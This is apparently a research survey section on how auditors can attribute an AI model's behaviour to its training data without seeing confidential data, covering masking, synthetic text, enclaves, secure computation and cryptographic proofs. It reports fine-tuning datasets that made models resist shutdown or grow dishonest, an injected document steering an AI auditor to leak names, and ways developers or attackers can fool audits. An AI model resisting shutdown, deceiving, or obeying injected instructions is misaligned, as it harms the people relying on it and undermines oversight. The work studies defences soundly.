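After ordinary masking, at least one attacker could still identify the person in 85.3% of the interviews. A combination of ordinary details, such as a job, a project and a period of time, often revealed the person's identity. False details worked better and defeated every attacker on 44 of the 143 interviews, but some attackers noticed the contradictions and dismissed them as transcription errors. False details would also be a poor choice for an audit, because the auditor couldn't tell which facts were real.

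These rates are probably higher than for most people, because Wen and Li chose people who had publicized themselves on Reddit. In 1,250 real interviews published by Anthropic, they found 43 matches (3.4%), which they could not definitively confirm. In a test on the same interviews, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) identified 9 of 33 scientists. Their paper, *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, also reports identifying pseudonymous users of the website Hacker News. A training set with millions of documents would expose many people even at 3.4%.

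Masking is better at protecting the hidden words than at concealing who the text is about. *SurrogateShield* (2026) reports a trial of 100 queries in which an AI attacker recovered 1.53% of the values masked with visible placeholders and none of those replaced with realistic substitutes. Even without recovering a patient's phone number, a reader may still work out who the patient is.

If a training document came from the public web, anyone may be able to find the original by searching for a snippet of it or for the words left after redaction. This may not harm the author, who has already published the text, but it would reveal that the developer used the page.

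### Describing a group instead of a person

For data in tables, a data holder can replace exact values with ranges. Suppose a bank explains a refused loan by describing a real customer who got one, a 34-year-old woman in a certain postcode who earns €52,000. A neighbor who knows her age and postcode could recognize her and learn her income. Goethals, Sörensen and Martens (2022), in *The privacy issue of counterfactual explanations*, call this an explanation linkage attack. They propose making the explanation k-anonymous, which means widening the values until at least k people in the data fit the description. The bank might then say "a woman in her thirties who earns €45,000 to €60,000".

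The wider description may no longer be true of everyone it covers. If the bank requires €50,000, an applicant who raises her income to €45,000 will be refused again. Goethals and colleagues use a measure called pureness to check whether the widened explanations are still valid. They find that widening only the explanations gives better results than widening the whole dataset.

*Feature-based Learning for Diverse and Privacy-Preserving Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) later reported less encouraging results with k set to 2, the smallest group that offers any protection. This protected sensitive attributes better in most cases but made the explanations much less valid, and an attacker could still infer some private information. K-anonymity is known to fail when everyone in the group shares the secret. If both people who fit the description have the same illness, the attacker learns the neighbor's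 illness without knowing which one is the neighbor. The method is also hard to apply to ordinary text, where almost any detail might help to identify someone.

### Do summaries help an investigator?

No published study appears to have tested redacted attribution in an audit, by giving some auditors the influential examples and others only redacted versions. The closest evidence comes from studies in which investigators had both summaries and the data.

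Egler and colleagues tested their agent on eight attacks and five harmless fine-tuning jobs, with 20 audits of each. In one version, the agent could query the model and read training examples one at a time. In another, it could also request a summary of the whole dataset. One model summarized the data in pieces, and another combined those summaries. The table shows how many attacks the agent caught when it wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless jobs. It also gives the chance that the agent rated an attack as riskier than a harmless job, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

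| What the agent could use | Attacks caught | Chance of rating the attack higher |
|---|---|---|
| Model queries | 1.4% | 0.563 |
| Model queries and examples | 20.3% | 0.788 |
| Model queries, examples and summaries | 43.7% | 0.833 |

Summaries also helped the agent catch an attack in which only 1% of the data was harmful, which it tended to miss when it read just a few examples. But the figures in the middle column are unstable, because the 1% limit depends on a single one of only 100 audits of harmless jobs. When the agent could also run a safety benchmark tailored to the suspected attack, adding summaries cut the share of attacks caught from 47.7% to 4.2%. The last column is more stable and suggests a smaller benefit. Because the agent could always read the original examples too, these results are evidence that summaries help an auditor decide where to look, but they provide little evidence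 on whether summaries can replace the examples.

Even unredacted training examples may not be enough to explain a model's behavior. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) automatically generated 6,575 datasets that look like ordinary fine-tuning data but cause unrelated behavior, such as resisting shutdown. On a sample of 64 datasets, machine learning researchers who read the data predicted a side effect correctly in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing and 86% for a leading language model. An auditor who has already seen the behavior has an easier task than predicting it, but redacted examples can't contain more information than the originals.

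In one reported case, a dataset about business skills made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest. The label "business skills" would have described the dataset accurately but would not have helped explain the dishonesty.

### Synthetic text with a privacy guarantee

A data holder can train a model on the original text with differential privacy, then have it write as many new examples as the auditor wants to read. The privacy guarantee covers everything the model writes. But the new text loses rare content, and sometimes content that isn't very rare.

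Liu, Rosenblatt and colleagues (2026) measured this loss in *ContinuousBench*, using about 200,000 records about fictional creatures. Each fact they tested appeared in roughly 200 records. They generated synthetic text from the records, trained a fresh copy of a 4-billion-parameter model on it and asked the model about the creatures. They did the same with recent news, testing facts that appeared in at least 200 articles.

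| Extra training text | Correct answers, creatures | Correct answers, news |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1% | 14.1% |
| Original | 96.4% | 70.4% |
| Synthetic, no privacy guarantee | 92.5% | 65.5% |
| Synthetic, ε = 100 | 13.7% | 20.6% |
| Synthetic, ε = 10 | 3.9% | 5.8% |

At ε = 10, the synthetic text about the creatures still resembled the originals in style and topic but lost nearly all the facts. A score for overall similarity fell only from 0.83 to 0.73. Liu and colleagues suspect that clipping during private training partly caused the loss of facts, because rare names and numbers produce large gradients, which clipping shrinks the most. The test measures what a model learns from the text, so a careful reader might find somewhat more in it. For the news, private synthetic text began to help only with facts that appeared in about 600 articles. The auditing game had only about 450 fake documents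 on 52 biases, or roughly nine per bias, so a private synthetic version would probably have lost most of the individual biases.

Some methods leave out rare texts on purpose. The method in *Distributed and Private Textual Data Synthesis from Embeddings* (2026) keeps synthetic text far from any original that has few others like it. On Yelp reviews, 20% of which were rare in this sense, the synthetic text covered 77% of the originals at ε = 4. On a dataset with 90% rare texts, it covered 3%. Turning off the noise raised this to 4%, because the method still excluded the rare texts. The method therefore removes the kind of text an auditor would look for when searching for a poisoned batch or a stray tag.

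*SynBench* (2025) compared private synthetic text on nine datasets and found that quality fell as the data differed more from what the generator had seen in pretraining. Synthetic versions of specialized records would therefore be worse than those of ordinary prose. It also found measurable signs in the synthetic text of which records were in the private training data, even with strong privacy settings, and notes that the privacy guarantee doesn't cover anything the generator saw in pretraining.

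Synthetic examples made without a privacy guarantee keep far more of the facts, but they can also reveal more about the originals. Attackers can use the synthetic examples alone to test whether a particular record was in the original data, and *Quantifying the Privacy of Counterfactuals by Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) applies the same kind of attack to counterfactual explanations. If a data holder wanted to show synthetic versions of only the 100 most influential examples, a strong guarantee would remove almost everything specific to those records because there are so few of them. Rewriting each example without a guarantee would preserve much more, but the data holder could safely show the results only to an auditor bound by a confidentiality agreement.

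## Can attribution be computed without showing the auditor the data?

Secure attribution runs the calculation on unredacted examples and gives the auditor only the result. It can use cryptography, protected hardware or code that the data holder runs for the auditor. The parties must trust someone different with each method.

| Route | Where the data goes | Whom the parties have to trust |
|---|---|---|
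| Secret sharing | To several machines, in pieces that look random | Enough of the machines' operators not to combine their pieces |
| Homomorphic encryption | To another machine, in encrypted form | Whoever holds the decryption key |
| Protected hardware | Into a chip that encrypts its memory | The chip's manufacturer and whoever has physical access to it |
| Auditor's code, run by the data holder | Nowhere | The data holder, to run the code honestly on the real data |

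### Calculating with numbers nobody can read

Secret sharing splits each number into random-looking pieces. To share 7 between two machines, a data holder could send 62 to one and 45 to the other. The pieces add up to 107, and the last two digits give 7. Either piece alone is consistent with any number from 0 to 99. If the data holder also shares 5 as 81 and 24, each machine can add its own two pieces and drop the hundreds, which gives 43 and 69. These add up to 112, and the last two digits give the correct sum, 12, although neither machine received the 7 or the 5.

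To multiply two shared numbers x and y, the machines have to exchange messages. In a common method, a dealer gives them shares of two random numbers, a and b, and of the product c = ab. The machines reveal d = x − a and e = y − b to each other, which discloses nothing about x or y because a and b are random. They can then compute shares of

xy = c + d·b + e·a + d·e

Many attribution methods rely on dot products of gradients, which are long sums of products. In secure multiparty computation, computing the gradients is harder than computing their dot products, because neural networks also use comparisons and exponentials, each of which takes many rounds of messages.

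With homomorphic encryption, one machine does the whole computation on encrypted numbers, and only the holder of the key can read the result. Each multiplication adds noise to the encrypted values, so the machine has to refresh them regularly, which is slow. In an audit, the data holder would normally keep the key, because anyone who has it can decrypt the training data. The data holder would then see the result before the auditor does.

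### Arc

Lycklama, Viand and colleagues (2024), in *Holding Secrets Accountable*, present Arc, a system for auditing models that several organizations train together without showing each other their data. One of their examples is a group of banks that want a better model of credit risk but can't pool their customers' records. An audit works as follows:

1. The data owners share their records among several machines, which train the model and issue a receipt that ties it to the data.
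2. A customer receives a prediction, along with an extended version of the receipt.
3. If the customer later questions the prediction, they submit it with the receipt and choose an audit function from a fixed list.
4. The data owners and the model's owner enter the data and the model again, and the machines check both against the receipt.
5. The machines compute the function and reveal the result only to the customer.

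Arc attributes a prediction to single examples with nearest-neighbor Shapley values, comparing the examples by the real model's internal representations of them. It attributes a prediction to a contributor by making the model unlearn that contributor's data with a little extra training and checking whether the prediction weakens. Lycklama and colleagues rejected influence functions because inverting the curvature matrix under secure computation would take too many resources.

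The table shows how long one epoch of secure training took, meaning one pass through the training data.

| Model | Parameters | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on income records | 3,000 | 119 seconds |
| Classifier for handwritten digits | 431,000 | 123 minutes |
| Classifier for small photographs | 3.9 million | 15 hours |
| BERT, a language model, on 2,500 samples | 85 million | 5.4 days |

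These times are for machines on a fast local network whose operators follow the rules, and the BERT figure is an extrapolation. Guarding against operators who cheat takes longer. The receipts added little time, from 5 seconds for the smallest model to 11 minutes for BERT.

The BERT samples had at most 128 tokens each, so at most 320,000 in total. Olmo 3's pretraining data is about 18 million times larger, so one pass through it at the same speed would take roughly 270,000 years, even with a model as small as BERT. Arc also works with models trained normally, so a developer could use secure computation only for the audit, but the audit would still have to process every training example it scores.

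### Influence functions and larger models

Influence functions can run under secure computation if someone inverts the curvature matrix beforehand, without encryption. *Data Appraisal Without Data Sharing* (Xu, van der Maaten and Hannun, 2020) does this for a buyer who wants to know, before paying for a dataset, whether it would improve a model. The buyer multiplies the average gradient on its test examples by the inverted matrix, using only its own data. The secure computation then only has to cover the gradients for the seller's examples and one dot product.

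In a test using logistic regression on datasets of handwritten digits with different amounts of label noise, the appraisals had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the datasets' true usefulness. The buyer and seller learn either a single number for the whole dataset or just one bit indicating whether that number is above a threshold.

In an audit of a chatbot, the developer usually has both the model and the data, so it can compute the attribution without encryption. Secure computation could still hide the auditor's query from the developer, or stop the developer from altering the calculation. It is more useful when the data belongs to several organizations that don't trust each other.

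Newer systems can handle larger models, though none of the following was built for attribution. *VeilTune* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned an adapter, a small set of extra parameters, for RoBERTa-large, a language model with about 355 million parameters. The entire training procedure for the adapter ran under secure computation on two servers. With 32 training examples, this took 2.5 hours and 3.9 terabytes of communication per server for sentences averaging 17 tokens, and 11.8 hours and 20.5 terabytes per server for reviews averaging 100 tokens. These figures leave out the work of the dealer, whom both sides must trust not to collude with the other.

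Computing gradients therefore takes about 1.7 seconds per sentence and 8.6 seconds per review. At these rates, 2.3 million examples, the size of Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning data, would take between 44 and 230 days. Additional servers could split the work, so secure attribution of fine-tuning data is at least conceivable for a model this small. Frontier models are far larger, and their fine-tuning examples are often much longer.

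Homomorphic encryption is further behind. *FELID* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports fine-tuning a two-layer BERT-style model on a batch of 16 examples in 650 seconds, eight times faster than earlier work. Running a model without training it is easier. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes running all 32 layers of an 8-billion-parameter model on an encrypted 128-token input, using one high-end chip. Gradient-based attribution would also need a backward pass for every training example.

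### Protected hardware

An enclave is a protected environment on a chip, which encrypts the enclave's memory so that even the machine's operator can't read it. An attribution audit in an enclave could work like this:

1. The auditor writes the attribution program, and the developer reviews it.
2. A cloud provider starts an enclave that contains the program.
3. The chip computes a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the software in the enclave and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip.
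4. The auditor and the developer check the signature and compare the hash with that of the program they approved. This check is called attestation.
5. The developer sends the model and training data to the enclave in encrypted form, and the auditor sends the query.
6. The program releases the agreed result, and the enclave shuts down.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) used enclaves to run safety benchmarks on Llama 3.1 8B. The enclaves had no graphics chips and little memory, so the researchers compressed the model to 4 bits per parameter. It produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 for an uncompressed version on an ordinary graphics chip. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on a similar machine without one and $0.12 on the graphics chip.

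Newer graphics chips have their own protected mode, which removes most of this overhead. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) found that language models ran only 1% to 3% slower on well-configured systems, but 30% to 40% slower on poorly configured ones. Training on eight chips was 10% to 13% slower. The largest model they ran had 397 billion parameters. They work for Confidential.ai, used a single machine and didn't test its security. If gradient-based attribution has a similar overhead to training, an enclave would add little to its already long running time. Scale would be the harder problem, because a large pretraining dataset needs many machines that can attest to one another.

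Progress with real, confidential models is recent. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by the privacy-software nonprofit OpenMined, describes a pilot with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute that used a small open-source model in place of Anthropic's own. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) tested a proprietary model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, on private safety prompts. The outside evaluators didn't see the model's parameters, and the enclave was meant to keep Google from seeing the prompts. Trask and colleagues say the main bottleneck was legal agreements and code review, not computing power.

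Their design lets each side hide parts of its code, as long as the hidden parts call only approved functions that can't send data out of the enclave. Rewriting Gemini's code to meet this condition was too much work, so the evaluators accepted some code that they couldn't inspect. Google also supplied the cloud and the service that signed and verified the attestation. The evaluators therefore had to trust Google, whose model they were testing, more than the design intends. The test didn't involve training data, and no published audit appears to have run attribution on a language model's training data in an enclave.

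Enclaves can fail against someone with physical access to the machine. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built a device for under $1,000 that sits between a server's processor and its memory. The processor always encrypts the same data at the same address in the same way, so they could match encrypted values to a list of known ones. This let them steal an attestation key from a fully updated Intel machine and sign false attestations with it. They then ran programs without protection while passing Nvidia's attestation check. They also extracted secret keys from an enclave on a recent AMD processor.

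Intel (2025) says its technology isn't meant to stop physical attacks of this kind, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for not planning a fix. A fix would require new hardware, which *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes as unrealistic to wait for. Some attacks don't require physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts the secret behind attestation on an older generation of AMD processors.

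Who houses the machine therefore matters. A developer that houses it could forge an attestation and report results from a program that never ran, while an auditor who houses it could read the training data. A cloud provider with no stake in the audit would be safer for both, but the largest cloud providers also develop AI models or invest in companies that do.

### Code that the data holder runs

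Remote execution needs neither cryptography nor special hardware. In a demonstration with EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, OpenMined acted as an outside evaluator of a training dataset that EleutherAI hosted privately. OpenMined's software, PySyft, organized the work into five steps:

1. The evaluator studies mock data, which has the same structure as the real data but invented contents.
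2. The evaluator writes a program and tests it on the mock data.
3. The data holder reviews the program and approves it or asks for changes.
4. The data holder runs the approved program on the real data.
5. The data holder inspects the results and decides what to release.

The evaluator asked whether the training data contained information about three fairly harmless biological agents, as substitutes for dangerous ones. The dataset had over 200,000 documents, including some from the UK AI Safety Institute about these agents. A keyword search flagged roughly 60 documents. EleutherAI inspected them and released only a summary, which included the figures below.

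| Search term | Share of flagged documents that were relevant | Share of relevant documents found |
|---|---|---|
| "subtilis" (a soil bacterium) | 79% | 79% |
| "influenza" | 21% | 57% |
| "RSV" (a respiratory virus) | 11% | 60% |

This was enough to answer yes or no, even though the search missed many relevant documents. EleutherAI could calculate these percentages because it already had a list of the relevant documents. A real auditor wouldn't have that list and, without seeing the documents, couldn't tell that most of the "RSV" matches were irrelevant. EleutherAI recommends that evaluators first measure how accurate their methods are on other data. It also suggests that developers could release small samples for the evaluator to read.

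The same procedure could run almost any attribution method at nearly its normal speed, since the data holder runs ordinary code on its own machines. It is the only approach in this section that could plausibly handle a frontier model's pretraining data today. But the data holder controls every step after the evaluator submits the program. EleutherAI acknowledges that evaluators need a way to confirm that the data holder ran the program as specified and on the promised data.

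### Hiding the data doesn't hide the answer

These methods protect the data used in a calculation, but they don't limit what the results reveal. An auditor who asks for the ten most influential documents will read ten confidential documents, however secure the calculation was. Arc's secrecy guarantee explicitly excludes anything that someone can infer from the result, and Lycklama and colleagues advise choosing the audit functions with special care. Without restrictions, an auditor could submit a program that copies out the dataset. Arc prevents this with a fixed list of functions, and PySyft relies on human review.

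Intermediate results can leak information too. Xie and colleagues studied earlier systems in which a company fine-tunes an adapter on a customer's data without seeing the data. These systems let the customer see some of the adapter's intermediate results. From a single batch of 32 examples, Xie and colleagues reconstructed an adapter that agreed with the original on 99.2% of test inputs. The systems' security proofs allowed the customer to see those results, so the attack didn't have to break the cryptography.

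An audit therefore needs to limit outputs as well as protect inputs. The UK Government Digital Service's *Using privacy enhancing technologies to enable international data sharing* (2025) describes a health-data pilot that does both. Approved programs run on cancer records inside the British and American institutions that hold them and return only summary figures, such as counts and averages. An enclave then combines the two countries' figures so that neither side sees the other's. An attribution audit could do the same with each source's total influence.

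The program could also add noise for differential privacy before it releases anything. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) proposes a way for an enclave to certify that a developer added the required noise during training, and a similar certificate might work for attribution. The auditor then wouldn't have to trust the developer to add the noise, but the amount of noise needed would stay the same.

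Repeated audits also remain a risk. Arc accepts only predictions that the model really made, so a customer can't submit invented ones, but the customer still chooses what to ask the model. With enough audits, they might collect many training records, much as Shokri and colleagues did, unless the system limits the number of audits or what each one reveals.

### When the auditor doesn't know what to ask

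Secure attribution works best when the auditor has a precise question, such as how much one archive contributed to a behavior. Many investigations don't start with one. In Anthropic's auditing game, one researcher checked almost 200 features in 90 minutes, looking at the training text behind each. If a developer had taken a day to approve each look, the same work would have taken most of a working year.

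Another team found a fake document after noticing an odd name in a training example. Mock data wouldn't have helped, because it copies the structure of the real data but not its contents. An auditor can use it to write code that runs, but not to find the mistake or strange phrase that suggests what to search for. Arc's fixed list has a similar limitation, since someone has to decide in advance which kinds of question an auditor may ask. Xu and colleagues noticed the problem in ordinary model development too, where a researcher who never sees the data can't easily debug a model. They therefore use secure computation only to appraise the data and expect the buyer to see it after the purchase.

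The developer also learns what the auditor suspects when it reviews a request for approval. A request to search for "reward model" would have revealed the auditors' theory, and a developer with something to hide could refuse the request or remove the evidence. An enclave can keep the search terms secret from the developer if both sides have approved the search program beforehand.

Approving types of query in advance would also save time, because the auditor could ask a series of questions without waiting for a person to review each one. For example, the developer could allow any count or total over at least 1,000 documents, with added noise and a limit on the combined privacy loss from all queries. These queries would help the auditor narrow down a source or a date, but the auditor still couldn't read an example and notice something unexpected.

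An AI auditor might be able to run inside the enclave, read the training data, investigate anything odd and release only a short report. Asad and Grunseid's results suggest that current hardware could run a capable model this way. But a written report can contain a patient's name or a supplier's code, either by mistake or because a document in the data instructed the AI to include it. Someone would have to check each report before the human auditor saw it, and if the developer did this, it could also remove findings.

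## How can an auditor check that the attribution is honest?

Suppose a publisher accuses a developer of training a chatbot on its archive, and an auditor asks how much the archive contributed to the chatbot's answers. A dishonest developer could run the attribution on a dataset that the model never trained on, leave the archive out of the real dataset, or change the scores before reporting them. An auditor who can't see the data is unlikely to notice any of this. Even an auditor who can see it may not notice, because the documents contain no record of which model trained on them.

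### Committing to the data

A developer can publish a commitment, a short fingerprint of a dataset, so that it can't secretly change the data later. The usual tool is a hash function, because in practice nobody can find two files with the same hash. To commit to many documents, the developer hashes each one, then hashes the results in pairs, and keeps hashing pairs until one hash remains. The developer publishes only this last hash, which is the root of a structure called a Merkle tree.

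To prove later that a document is in the tree, the developer supplies one neighboring hash from each level, and the auditor recomputes the root. For the 2.3 million examples in Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning data, this would take about 22 hashes. If the developer sorts the tree by hash, it can also prove that a document is absent by showing two adjacent hashes that the document's hash would fall between. The auditor doesn't see the text of any other document.

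*PoT* (Sun and Zhang, 2023) tested proofs of presence and absence on a training set of 50,000 images. Checking ten images took at most 79 milliseconds, and the answer was always right, whereas the best membership inference attack the paper cites was right at most 63.7% of the time. But the proofs rely on hashes, which match only exact copies, so a developer could truthfully prove that an article is absent from the training data even if the data includes a copy with one extra space.

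The commitment also has to come before anyone complains, or the developer could commit to a cleaned-up dataset. It covers only a list of files and doesn't prove that the model learned from them. In Sun and Zhang's design, a government first verifies that the model trained on the committed data, which is much harder than checking hashes.

### Why additions are harder to catch than omissions

A developer can prove that a document was in the training data with the document and a few hashes, but to prove that no other documents were used, it must account for everything that ever changed the model's parameters. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) gives the example of a developer that trains first on privately scraped data and then on the data it admits to. That developer's list would be incomplete even though the model was trained on every document in it.

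Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed some of the first checks for this. The developer gives the auditor its data, its code and the checkpoints it saved during training. To stop the developer from inventing a dataset that fits the checkpoints, the starting parameters and the order of the data both depend on

seed = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₙ), r)

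where H is a hash function, d₁ to dₙ are the documents and r is a random number. Changing one character in one document would give a completely different order, which would no longer match the checkpoints.

The auditor can test the match because a model briefly does better on text it has just read. Choi and colleagues measure this as

memorization of d = average loss on unseen text − loss on d

In a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, memorization of a text peaked at the checkpoint right after the model had trained on it. An auditor who tested 1% of the data could tell when the developer had skipped as little as 5% of the documents it claimed to have used. The new tests added about 1.3% to the computation needed for training.

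This test can't detect documents that the developer secretly added, because the auditor can't measure the loss on a document without having it. When Choi and colleagues added undisclosed data to one segment of training, the memorization test showed nothing unusual. The parameters did move suspiciously far in that segment, and retraining the segment on the disclosed data gave a different result. But retraining every segment would take as much computing power as training the model. If a share f of the segments contains hidden data and the auditor retrains k segments at random, then

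chance of catching it = 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

Twenty retrainings would catch hidden data 88% of the time if it were in a tenth of the segments, but only 2% of the time if it were in one segment out of a thousand. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't yet detect copyright violations or planted backdoors, since both can involve very little data. The method also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, where the model generates the data during training.

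The auditor sees all the data in this scheme. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) suggests instead giving the auditor only hashes and running the checks on a trusted cluster with no outside connection or permanent storage.

### Proving the training run

With a zero-knowledge proof, a developer can convince an auditor that a calculation on committed data gave a certain result, without revealing the data. For training, the developer would prove that each step used the committed documents and produced the next set of parameters. A proof covering every step, from random starting parameters to the finished model, would also rule out secret additions to the training data.

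Such proofs take a lot of computing power. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) explains that training is harder to prove than running a model because gradients, the optimizer's state and random sampling all add to the calculation. The table combines figures from *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) and *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026). The times exclude the commitments, which can take longer than the proof.

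| Year | What the proof covers | Model | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | A training run | Logistic regression, about 1,000 parameters | 10 minutes |
| 2024 | One training step | Image classifier, 10.1 million parameters | 15 minutes |
| 2025 | One fine-tuning step for an adapter | Language models, 3 to 13 billion parameters | 2 to 4 minutes |
| 2026 | The finished model's loss on chosen texts | Language models, 1.1 to 13 billion parameters | 41 to 131 seconds |

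The third row describes *VeriLoRA* (2025), which hides both the training data and the parameters. It works on models with billions of parameters because only a small adapter changes while the rest of the model stays fixed, so the proof doesn't cover the data used to train the original model. At two to four minutes per step, a run of 10,000 steps would take two to four weeks to prove on one chip, about a thousand times as long as the training itself. With the same overhead, proving a two-month pretraining run on the hardware that performed it would take more than 160 years.

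Liang and colleagues avoid this by not proving the training. The developer commits to the finished model, the auditor then picks some texts, and the developer proves the model's loss on them. A publisher could use this to get trustworthy loss figures for its articles from a model it can't inspect. But a low loss on an article is only weak evidence that the model trained on it, and the proof doesn't cover the training data.

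*ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) also skips the individual steps. Its proofs tie a model's answer to a dataset signed by an authority such as a hospital, and take less than a second to produce. They give a statistical guarantee that the model could not have reached its current state without exposure to the signed data, but they don't rule out exposure to other data.

Proofs of training may not keep the developer's training procedure secret either, because anyone who checks a proof has to know which procedure it is about (*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, 2025).

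A developer can use less computation by committing to results during training and proving only a few randomly chosen steps afterward. Xia and colleagues describe a fine-tuning system that commits to intermediate results and later repeats a sample of the work in protected hardware. The system slowed training by 11% to 36%. For a 14-billion-parameter model, it stored 179 to 304 gigabytes per 2,048 examples, which would be roughly 200 to 340 terabytes for 2.3 million examples. A large developer could afford that. Sampling would still tend to miss an addition confined to a few steps.

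Even a complete proof covers only the committed documents, not how they were produced. For the model that learned to prefer owls, a proof could show that it trained only on lists of numbers, without revealing that a model with the same preference generated them.

### Were the scores computed correctly?

*ZK-VALUE* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a marketplace where hospitals sell patient data to a drug company. The operator divides a $1 million payment according to each hospital's Shapley values. It could quietly move 5% of the payout from a small rural hospital to a large client, and nobody could recompute the Shapley values without seeing the patient records.

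In their solution, each hospital and the buyer publish commitments to their data, and the operator proves that the scores follow from the committed data by the agreed formula. To keep the proof manageable, the method sorts similar records into buckets and counts them instead of comparing every pair. In tests on datasets of up to 60,000 records, checking a proof took less than 4.6 seconds. The scores were about as good at finding mislabeled records as ordinary nearest-neighbor Shapley values, but neither explains a neural network's behavior. Arc, the secure auditing system, also ties its results to committed data.

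A correct calculation can still produce bad scores if the method is poor or the developer fed it unrepresentative samples. Karchmer, Pawelczyk and Neel (2025), in *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution*, therefore check how well the scores predict what happens when the training data changes. Let xᵢ be 1 if example i is in a subset of the training data and −1 if it isn't, and let f(x) be the model's behavior after training on that subset. Scores a₁ to aₙ have the error

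error = average over random subsets of [f(x) − Σ aᵢxᵢ]²

Karchmer and colleagues show why it isn't enough to estimate the scores' error by retraining on some random subsets of the data, and accept the scores if the error is below a threshold. For example, a marketplace that pays contributors in proportion to their scores could compute the scores honestly, then halve them all to save half the money.

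Suppose each subset includes each example with probability ½. Changing the scores from their best values then raises the error by the sum of the squared changes. If the best scores have an error of 0.02 and their squares add up to 0.08, halving them raises the error to 0.04, so an auditor who accepts any error below 0.05 would accept both sets. Halving is harmless if the auditor only wants to know which documents mattered most, because the order stays the same. Slightly raising the scores of a favored group is worse, because it changes the order and can add just as little error.

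### The gap to the best possible scores

Karchmer and colleagues' protocol tests whether the error is within a tolerance ε of the lowest error that any set of scores could achieve. The auditor can estimate this lowest error without finding the best scores, using a technique from earlier work by Saunshi and colleagues. It involves retraining on pairs of overlapping subsets and multiplying the two results. If ρ measures how closely the subsets match, the average product is

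B₀ + B₁ρ + B₂ρ² + …

B₁ is the part of the behavior that individual scores can explain. B₂ and the later terms come from interactions between examples, and their sum is the lowest possible error.

Estimating this takes on the order of 1/ε³ retrainings. The protocol gives most of that work to the developer:

1. The auditor sends the developer a list of random subsets, with the random seeds to use for training on them. It secretly marks some for checking.
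2. The developer trains a model on each subset and returns the models along with its attribution scores.
3. The auditor retrains the marked models and rejects the scores if any of them don't match.
4. The auditor uses the developer's models to estimate the lowest possible error, and its own retrainings on other subsets to estimate the error of the scores. It rejects the scores if the gap is too large.

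A developer that faked many of the models would probably fail step 3, and faking a few would hardly change the estimate in step 4. The auditor has to retrain on the order of 1/ε² models, which is 100 times a constant for ε = 0.1. This number doesn't depend on how many training examples there are, just as the number of people a pollster has to interview hardly depends on the size of the country. Checking scores for many queries at once adds only a little work.

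One hundred retrainings may be reasonable for a small classifier or a short fine-tuning run, but no one will retrain a frontier model that many times for an audit. The auditor also needs the training data, or a trusted machine that can train on it. The protocol protects the auditor from a dishonest developer, but it doesn't keep the data confidential from the auditor. It also assumes that both sides have the right dataset.

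Step 3 requires two parties to get the same model from the same data and seed, but different chips can round numbers differently. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) addresses this problem for a trusted auditor who repeats the whole training run. In one small test, training took 11 seconds and auditing took 13.5 seconds.

An honest developer could also fail the check. Karchmer and colleagues note that scores from an approximation such as influence functions may be too far from the best ones to pass. This would probably happen often with language models, because most practical methods predict the results of retraining only loosely. The auditor couldn't tell whether the method was bad or the developer was dishonest.

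A developer can also hide a large combined effect within the tolerance. Suppose a behavior, measured from −1 to 1, depends equally on 100 documents, so each has a best score of 0.01. The behavior measures 1 when the model is trained on all of them and −1 when it is trained on none. If the developer reports a score of zero for all 100, the error rises by only 100 × 0.01² = 0.01, because a random subset usually contains about half of the documents, which keeps the behavior near zero. To catch this, the auditor would need a tolerance below 0.01, which requires more than about 10,000 retrainings. If the auditor already suspected those documents, a single retraining without them would reveal their effect.

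### Scores that are correct but rigged

A party can also change its scores by altering the inputs to the calculation, without altering the calculation itself. Gao, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed*, studied federated learning, where several participants train a shared model without pooling their data. In each round, every participant trains the model on its own data and sends the resulting update to a server, which combines the updates and scores each participant's contribution.

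The attacker in their study adds a small batch of synthetic examples to its real data, labeled with categories that are rare or missing there. It adjusts these examples until they push the model in the direction it was already moving, by a normal amount, so its update looks helpful and ordinary. Across several datasets, models and scoring methods, this consistently raised the attacker's score. The shared model stayed as accurate as before, and defenses designed to catch unusual updates didn't detect the attack. In the illustrated example, most honest participants' shares of the credit fell, although a few stayed the same or rose slightly.

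A proof that the server followed its formula would not have helped, because the server did follow it. A developer with full control of its training data would have even more ways to do this. It could add paraphrases of a publisher's articles from other sources, which would shrink each article's leave-one-out effect even though the model had learned just as much from the archive's content.

### Cheaper checks

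An auditor could give the developer a few documents about invented facts before training, then ask after training for the attribution of answers about those facts. If those documents didn't rank near the top, something would be wrong with the scores or the dataset. Each fact should appear in only one document, because gradient methods did worse in Yu and colleagues' experiments when many documents taught the same fact.

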